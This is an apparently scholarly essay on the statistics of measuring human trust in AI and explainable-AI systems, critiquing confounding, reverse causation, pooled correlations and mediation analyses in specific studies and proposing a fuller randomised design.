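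*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale produces ratings that are too favourable. This matters a lot for a claim such as "most users trust the system", but less for correlations, because adding one point to everyone's score would not change a correlation. The correlation would fall only if so many people scored near the top that the scale could no longer distinguish between them.

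Later tests of the scale have mostly supported two scores instead of one. Randall Spain and colleagues found separate trust and distrust factors for automation in 2008. Sebastian Perrig and colleagues found the same for an AI that valued houses, but that AI always worked well, so their study couldn't show how the scale performs with a bad system. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with videos of AI that failed. Whether the AI worked or failed explained 45% of the variance in trust scores, so the scale does respond to how trustworthy a system is. But the failures were obvious. One chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The scale may not detect the small difference that an explanation makes.

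How researchers score the scale can change their conclusions. Some reverse the scores of the five distrust statements and average all 12 items, as the scale's creators intended, while others score trust and distrust separately. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the separate trust score was more closely related to positive feelings (0.41) than to negative ones (−0.32). If the trust and distrust scores vary by about the same amount, combining them would change these correlations to about 0.34 and −0.41. Two researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same answers about whether trust depends more on positive or negative feelings.

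Many researchers also change the wording of trust scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the original questions, for instance by replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence", and few check whether the scale still works. They made a similar replacement but tested the result. For explainable AI, Mangold and colleagues recommend a newer scale that measures trust in the system giving the explanations. Robert Hoffman and colleagues assembled it from existing scales, and Perrig and colleagues later validated and adapted it. The only validated scale for explanations themselves that Mangold and colleagues know of measures satisfaction, and a person can be satisfied with an explanation that misdescribes what the model did.

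## When does a correlation show that one thing causes another?

A correlation between trust and another measure shows that one causes the other only if researchers can rule out the other ways it could have arisen, and in most studies of trust in AI they can't. Even with perfect questionnaires, a third factor may affect both measures, the causation may run in the opposite direction, or the correlation may come from combining data from different people. Random assignment solves these problems for whatever the researchers assign, such as an explanation, but not for trust. Nearly all the studies below measure trust in the system or its output, and none measures trust in the explanation.

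Reviews sometimes blur the difference between correlation and cause. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* records which properties were related in 82 studies. It counts a relation in a quantitative study if two measures correlated significantly, and in a qualitative study if the researchers wrote that one property affected another. Readers can't tell from the resulting list which relations are only correlations.

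### A third factor

Suppose people who like AI in general trust a particular system more and are also keener to use it. Suppose also that general attitude has a standardised coefficient of 0.7 with both trust and intention to use, and that trust has no effect on intention. Trust and intention will still correlate at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), which is higher than the average correlation of 0.409 in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis.

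General attitude is a confounder here, a factor that affects both measures and so makes them move together. The usual remedy is to measure the confounder and hold it constant statistically. With a perfect measure of attitude, the correlation of 0.49 would fall to zero. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, random error leaves a correlation of 0.22:

(0.49 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) = 0.22

The attitude score correlates at 0.586 (0.7 × √0.7) with both trust and intention, and the product of these two correlations is 0.343. Among people with the same score, some actually like AI more than others, and those who do will still report both more trust and more willingness to use the system.

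*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that large samples make this problem worse. In the example above, a study of 50 people would have about a one in three chance of finding a significant relation between trust and intention after adjusting for attitude, although trust has no effect. The chance would be about 61% with 100 people and 97% with 300. In some of the paper's simulations, nearly every study produced a false finding of this kind. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that allow for the error in each measure.

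### Agreement and difficulty

A confounder can also be a feature of the case, such as how easy an image is to read. The model is usually more certain about an easy image, and the clinician is more likely to reach the same diagnosis as the model. Clinicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues reported 2.75 points more trust when they agreed with the AI. If clinicians agreed with 85% of a model's high-certainty diagnoses and 65% of its low-certainty ones, their average trust would be 0.55 points higher for the high-certainty diagnoses (0.20 × 2.75), even if they never saw how certain the model was.

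Researchers can control for agreement by comparing only cases where the clinician and the AI agree. They should use the diagnosis the clinician made before seeing the AI's, because a clinician might later agree with the AI because its certainty figure is high. Holding that later agreement constant would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

Chanda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.087 between clinicians' trust and how closely the AI's reasons resembled their own, using only cases where the clinician and the AI agreed. They then repeated the calculation with trust ratings from the previous phase, when clinicians saw the AI's diagnoses but not its reasons. If the correlation arose because some lesions are easier to diagnose, it should have appeared in that phase too, but it was −0.05 and not statistically significant. This makes it more likely that the explanations caused the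 small correlation.

Difficulty is harder to separate from the AI's performance, because AI systems tend to make more mistakes on hard tasks. In *Guided By AI* (2024), about 300 people explored data with suggestions from an AI, in an easy or a hard version of the task. The researchers expected more trust in the hard version but found slightly less. The AI's lower accuracy in that version could explain this, but accuracy had almost no correlation with trust, either overall (0.05) or within the hard version (−0.07).

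The difference in trust may also be due to chance. Its p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in only one direction, and the observed difference was opposite to the one predicted. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

### Which came first?

Trust can also affect how well people think a system performs. Someone who trusts a system may overlook its mistakes or blame them on, say, a blurred image. In Shin and Chan-Olmsted's model of fake news detectors, perceived performance affects trust, while in Zhao and colleagues' model of teaching tools, trust affects expected performance. Both directions are plausible, and a single survey can't show which is right.

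Some researchers reverse the usual order, in which trust leads to use. *Trust by design in AI-augmented procurement systems* treats trust as a result of using AI. In the simpler of its two models, the coefficient from use to trust was −0.41. The second model added indirect paths through explainability and human oversight. Its direct coefficient was close to zero, and its indirect effect was 0.31. Direct and indirect effects normally add up to the total effect, so using AI seems to reduce trust in the first model and increase it in the second. Other paths in the simpler model might account for some of the gap, but the conclusion clearly depends on which causal paths the researchers assumed.

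The order in which two things are measured can rule out one direction of causation. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians stated their intention to use AI before they saw any recommendations, so their trust in the recommendations can't have caused that intention. But a general liking for AI could have increased both.

Repeated ratings have a similar problem. Clinicians who trusted one recommendation more tended to trust the next one more (standardised coefficient 0.264). They may have carried an impression of the AI from one case to the next, or some may just give higher ratings than others in general.

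### When pooling people misleads

A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the relationship within each person. In this invented example, three users each rate their trust in two outputs.

| User | Model's certainty | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, then 60% | 3, then 2 |
| B | 70%, then 80% | 5, then 4 |
| C | 90%, then 100% | 7, then 6 |

The correlation between certainty and trust across all six ratings is 0.83, yet each user trusted the more certain output less. Users who saw higher certainty on average also reported more trust on average, perhaps because they worked on easier cases. A developer who relied on this correlation might make the model display higher certainty and find that every user trusted it less.

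Within-person models separate the two patterns by splitting each value into the person's average and the difference from that average. User A's average certainty is 55%, so the two certainties become −5 and +5, and the trust ratings become +0.5 and −0.5. The other two users have the same differences. The correlation between the certainty and trust differences is −1, while the correlation between the three users' average certainty and average trust is +1.

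*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) splits trust in this way. Its 56 participants, mostly engineering students, each judged an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject its help, use it but check the output, or delegate the task fully.

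When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% interval 7 to 31). A participant who normally had an even chance of choosing a higher level would have a 94% chance. The odds were about 80 times as high for people whose average trust was one point higher than other people's (28 to 231). This figure may be larger because it includes stable differences between people, such as their general attitude to AI. Comparing participants with their own average excludes these differences, but the result could still reflect differences between videos. For example, a convincing answer could increase both trust and willingness to delegate.

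Averaging pooled decisions can also make a relation look much stronger than it is, because averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped decisions from all participants by the participant's level of trust, then correlated trust with the share of decisions in each group where people switched to the AI's answer. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across tasks. Suppose people at five levels of trust, with equal numbers of decisions at each, switch 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of the time. The five averages correlate perfectly with trust, but the correlation across individual decisions is only 0.14.

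### Following people over time

Within-person models are more useful when researchers measure the same people several times, because they can then test whether a change in one measure comes before a change in another. Fu, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation*, surveyed 450 students about their AI teaching assistants three times, four weeks apart. Their model separates each student's stable levels of trust and perceived fairness from the deviations at each survey. They then use it to test whether students who trust the assistant more than usual in one survey see it as fairer than usual in the next, after accounting for how fair it seemed to them before.

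Coefficients from trust to later fairness were between 0.09 and 0.14 in a model that removes stable differences between students, and between 0.13 and 0.19 in a standard model that doesn't. Stable differences accounted for 38–47% of the variance in the students' answers, so ignoring them can easily make changes in trust look more important than they are.

Coefficients in the reverse direction, from fairness to later trust, were between 0.03 and 0.07, and none was significant. Fu and colleagues conclude that changes in trust precede changes in fairness more reliably than the reverse. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they tested whether each set of coefficients was zero, not whether the two sets differed. The largest coefficient from trust to fairness was 0.14, and the matching coefficient from fairness to trust was 0.06. The difference of 0.08 has a standard error of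 about 0.06 if the two estimates are independent, so chance could explain it.

Following people over time also doesn't remove confounders that change. For example, getting a good mark with the assistant's help may make a student trust it more straight away and see it as fair a few weeks later, even if trust has no effect on perceived fairness.

### Explanation, trust and use

Mediation models divide an effect into the part that passes through a third factor, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. In many studies of explainable AI, researchers assume that explanations increase trust, which increases use.

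If researchers show explanations to a randomly chosen half of their participants, any difference in trust or use between the two groups, beyond chance, is an effect of the explanations. But within each group, trust also varies with people's attitudes, experience and the cases they happened to see, and these factors may also affect use. Randomising the explanation doesn't randomise trust, so the estimated effect of trust on use is as open to confounding as it would be in a survey.

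For example, suppose explanations increase trust by 0.4 standard deviations, but neither explanations nor trust affects intention to use the system. A general attitude to AI makes trust and intention correlate at 0.49 within each group, as in the earlier example. A standard mediation analysis will multiply 0.4 by 0.49 and estimate that explanations increase intention by about 0.20 standard deviations through trust. It will also estimate a direct effect of −0.20, because the two effects have to add up to the true total of zero. The researchers might wrongly conclude that explanations make people more willing to use the system by building trust, but less willing by taking time to read.

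Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state the assumption that a mediation analysis needs, which they call sequential ignorability. It has two parts, here applied to explanations and trust:

- Among people with the same measured background characteristics, chance alone determines who sees an explanation.
- Among people with the same characteristics who also saw the same version of the system, trust is unrelated to anything else that affects use.

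Random assignment guarantees the first part but not the second. The second part also fails if the explanation changes something else that affects both trust and use. For instance, an explanation might help people understand the system, and better understanding might make them both trust it and use it more. Measuring understanding and adjusting for it solves the problem only under further assumptions.

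Imai and colleagues also show why the indirect effect is so hard to observe. For one person, it is:

indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Here Y is the person's use of the system, and the first 1 means that they see an explanation. M(1) is their trust with an explanation, and M(0) is their trust without one. The second term is how much they would use the system if they saw the explanation but trusted the system only as much as they would without it, which nobody can ever observe.

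Their main example is an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley in which 136 students watched one of two randomly assigned news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the second report rated public order as more important (5.43 against 4.75) and were less tolerant of the Klan (2.59 against 3.13), although the difference in tolerance was not statistically significant. Students' political views could affect both their concern about public order and their tolerance, so a correlation between the two would not show that the concern made them less tolerant. Similarly, a general attitude to AI could affect both trust and use.

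The assumption can't be tested directly, even in a randomised experiment. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend calculating how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest linear case, the indirect effect disappears if the confounder explains all of the correlation between trust and use within each group. If that correlation is 0.30, a general attitude with a coefficient of 0.55 for both trust and use would be enough (0.55² = 0.30). Readers can then judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

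Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that experiments can't remove every threat to conclusions about mediators. Researchers could try to change trust directly, for example by showing some people an expert's endorsement, but this might also make the system seem more useful.

Differences between people can also distort estimates of how much explanations affect use through trust. Suppose explanations raise trust by one point for half of users, but trust doesn't affect how often these people use the system. For the other half, explanations don't change trust, but each extra point of trust raises use by one point. Both effects average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives an indirect effect of 0.25, even though the true indirect effect is zero for every user.

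### Heatmaps and trust

In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) randomly assigned AI heatmaps, which use colour to show which parts of an image influenced the AI. They then fitted a path model that runs from heatmaps to trust to use of the AI. The analysis covered 209 people, who each judged 50 images. Some judged from body shapes whether people were obese, and others had the harder task of judging from faces whether people were drowsy.

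Participants saw heatmaps that were easy to interpret, heatmaps that were hard to interpret, or no heatmaps. Some decided whether to hand each image to the AI before seeing its answer, and the rest saw its answer and then accepted or rejected it. After every ten images, participants rated how well words such as "reliable" and "secure" described the AI.

Maehigashi and colleagues conclude that in the harder task, clearer heatmaps increased trust, while simply displaying a heatmap reduced it. The first conclusion has a good basis, because a separate group had rated how easy the heatmaps were to interpret. The second may come from how the researchers coded the data. They gave people without heatmaps an interpretability score of zero, although the scale ran from 1 to 5. The coefficient for displaying a heatmap is therefore the estimated effect of a heatmap with a score of zero, which the scale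 doesn't allow. If that coefficient were −1.5 and each point of interpretability added 0.5, a heatmap with a score of 3 would have no overall effect on trust.

The assumption of sequential ignorability matters most for the path from trust to use. In the drowsiness task, this path was negative, so people who considered the AI more competent and reliable used it less. Maehigashi and colleagues had told participants that the AI would learn from their answers, and suggest that people who trusted it chose to teach it.

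But use may have affected trust instead. The researchers calculated how often people used the AI in each block of ten images, and participants rated their trust at the end of the block. The study paired each person's trust and use within each of the five blocks, so its statistical model apparently treats trust as a cause of decisions that people had already made. People who handed more images to the AI also saw more of its answers. In a preliminary experiment, participants were more accurate than the AI, so heavy users may have noticed more mistakes and trusted it less. This can't explain why the path from trust to use was also negative among people who saw every answer. Unmeasured differences between participants, such as their skill at spotting drowsiness, might explain both results.

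The analysis also makes the results look more certain than they are. Each of the four path models uses about 250 to 275 rows of data from only about 50 people, with up to five rows per person. If half of the variance in trust comes from stable differences between people, five ratings from one person provide about as much information as 1.7 ratings from different people.

The researchers' original models did not fit the data, so they added a path between two kinds of trust and a measure of the AI's accuracy. Adding accuracy was sensible because clear and unclear heatmaps came from different AI models. But the revised models fit well partly because the researchers had changed them to suit these data, and only new data could test them fairly. Comparing how often people used the AI with and without heatmaps would show the total effect of heatmaps on use and would not require the assumption about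 trust.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) likewise controlled only the first step in the sequence, the cues about how many functions an AI assistant had. A single survey then measured how versatile, intelligent and human-like the assistant seemed. People who found it more versatile also found it more intelligent (coefficient 0.595), and those who found it more intelligent trusted it more. Assigning the cues supports conclusions about their effects, but it can't show that seeming intelligent caused the trust.

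### A chain built from one survey

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* describes a longer sequence in which explainability leads to understanding, then to trust, then to a belief that one's trust is well calibrated, and finally to reliance. The evidence comes entirely from one survey, in which people rated an AI system of their own choice and the researcher did not assign them to different conditions. All five measures are the users' own judgements, including how much they rely on the system.

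| Step in the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explainability to understanding | 0.349 |
| Understanding to trust | 0.388 |
| Trust to belief in one's own calibration | 0.631 |
| Belief in one's own calibration to reliance | 0.600 |

Multiplying the four coefficients gives an indirect effect of 0.051. The plain correlation between explainability and reliance was 0.221, so the full sequence accounts for less than a quarter of it.

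The correlations would fit a different causal order equally well. If trust affects reliance only through people's belief that their trust is well calibrated, trust and reliance should correlate at 0.38 (0.631 × 0.600), which is fairly close to the observed 0.42. But the predicted correlation is also 0.38 if reliance makes people believe that their trust is well calibrated, and this belief makes them trust the system more. For example, someone who uses a chatbot every day may well decide that they must be good at judging when to trust it. The prediction is again 0.38 if the belief comes first and increases both trust and reliance.

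Perceived accuracy may confound the relationship between explainability and trust. People who found their system more explainable also tended to find it more accurate (r = 0.545). The statistical model's coefficients imply a correlation of 0.47 between explainability and trust, of which about 0.20 comes through understanding and 0.27 from the overlap with perceived accuracy. Explanations may make a system seem more accurate, but people may also rate a system as more explainable because they think it is accurate.

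The paper warns against inferring cause, yet it recommends that developers combine explanations with information about accuracy and help users learn about AI. That may be good advice, but the survey can't show that following it would change anyone's trust or reliance.

### Correlations can still be useful

A correlation can help with prediction even if it doesn't show that one thing causes another. For example, a hospital planning training might want to predict which staff will use a new tool. If trust and intention to use the tool correlate at 0.409, about 63% of the people in the top half for trust will also be in the top half for intention, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. This is useful to the hospital even if a general attitude to AI explains the whole correlation.

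In *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, users' early trust in generative AI predicted their intention to continue using it about 18 months later, and explained about 15% of the variance in that intention. Predictions of reliance may be weaker. In the cognitive-transparency survey, the statistical model reduced the squared error in predicting trust by 47% compared with guessing the average, but by only 10% for reliance, when tested on respondents whose data had not been used to fit it.

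Correlations can also help researchers decide which relationships to test in experiments, which cost more than surveys. But this screening can miss real effects. If developers mostly add explanations to systems that people distrust, explanations could increase trust without being correlated with it.

Predictions from a correlation become unreliable when someone tries to change one of the measures. If a general attitude causes both trust in a tool and intention to use it, a hospital that persuades its staff to trust the tool won't make them keener to use it. Trust may then stop predicting use, because some people will report high trust for a new reason.

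### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers can learn much more by varying several factors independently in one experiment. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), an early example, used preregistered experiments on 1,511 people to compare the effects of making a model interpretable and of telling people whether its predictions had come true. Interpretability did not reliably increase trust, while feedback had a larger and more consistent effect. Both had only modest effects on how well people did the task. Zhu and colleagues also varied factors independently in their smartwatch experiment, so they could tell the effect of regulatory approval from that of high performance.

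A fuller study could apply the same approach to certainty, accuracy, correctness and explanations.

| Does trust depend on... | What the researchers randomise | When participants rate their trust |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence? | Whether each case shows the model's real certainty | After each output |
| Observed accuracy? | Whether a person works with a more or less accurate model | After each block of cases |
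| Correctness? | Whether a person sees a right or wrong answer to the same case | After each output, before any feedback |
| Explanations? | Whether a person sees explanations | After each output and each block |

To find the effect of displaying certainty, researchers would measure the gap in trust between high- and low-certainty outputs, both with the certainty figure visible and with it hidden. The effect is the gap when the figure is visible minus the gap when it is hidden. In the dermatology study, it was −0.08 points (−0.01 with the labels visible, minus 0.07 with them hidden). Using real certainty figures avoids misleading participants. Researchers could instead assign different figures to the same case, but they would then be showing some badly calibrated figures and would need to tell participants afterwards that the figures were not real.

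To test the effect of correctness, researchers would prepare a right and a wrong answer to each case and randomly choose which one each participant sees. Cases with right answers would then be as difficult, on average, as cases with wrong answers, unlike in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment.

The study would need about 785 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for a factor that varies between people, such as explanations. It could test the effect of accuracy with the same participants. Testing whether explanations work better with an accurate model would take about 3,100 people, if accuracy changes the effect of explanations by 0.2 standard deviations.

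Researchers should also follow participants for several weeks. Participants could rate their trust at the start of each session, before the system records whether they accept its advice and how often they choose to use it. Researchers could ask about intention to use the system on a different day. A randomly chosen group could skip the trust questions so that researchers can check whether answering them changes how people behave.

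The effect of trust on use would still be the hardest to identify, because researchers can't assign trust directly. They could let some participants see the AI succeed early on and others see it fail, but this would also change how well people think it performs. The preregistered plan should therefore treat the total effect of each randomised factor on use as the main result. Any estimate of how much of that effect passes through trust should be a secondary result, reported with a calculation of how strong a confounder would have to be to explain it away.
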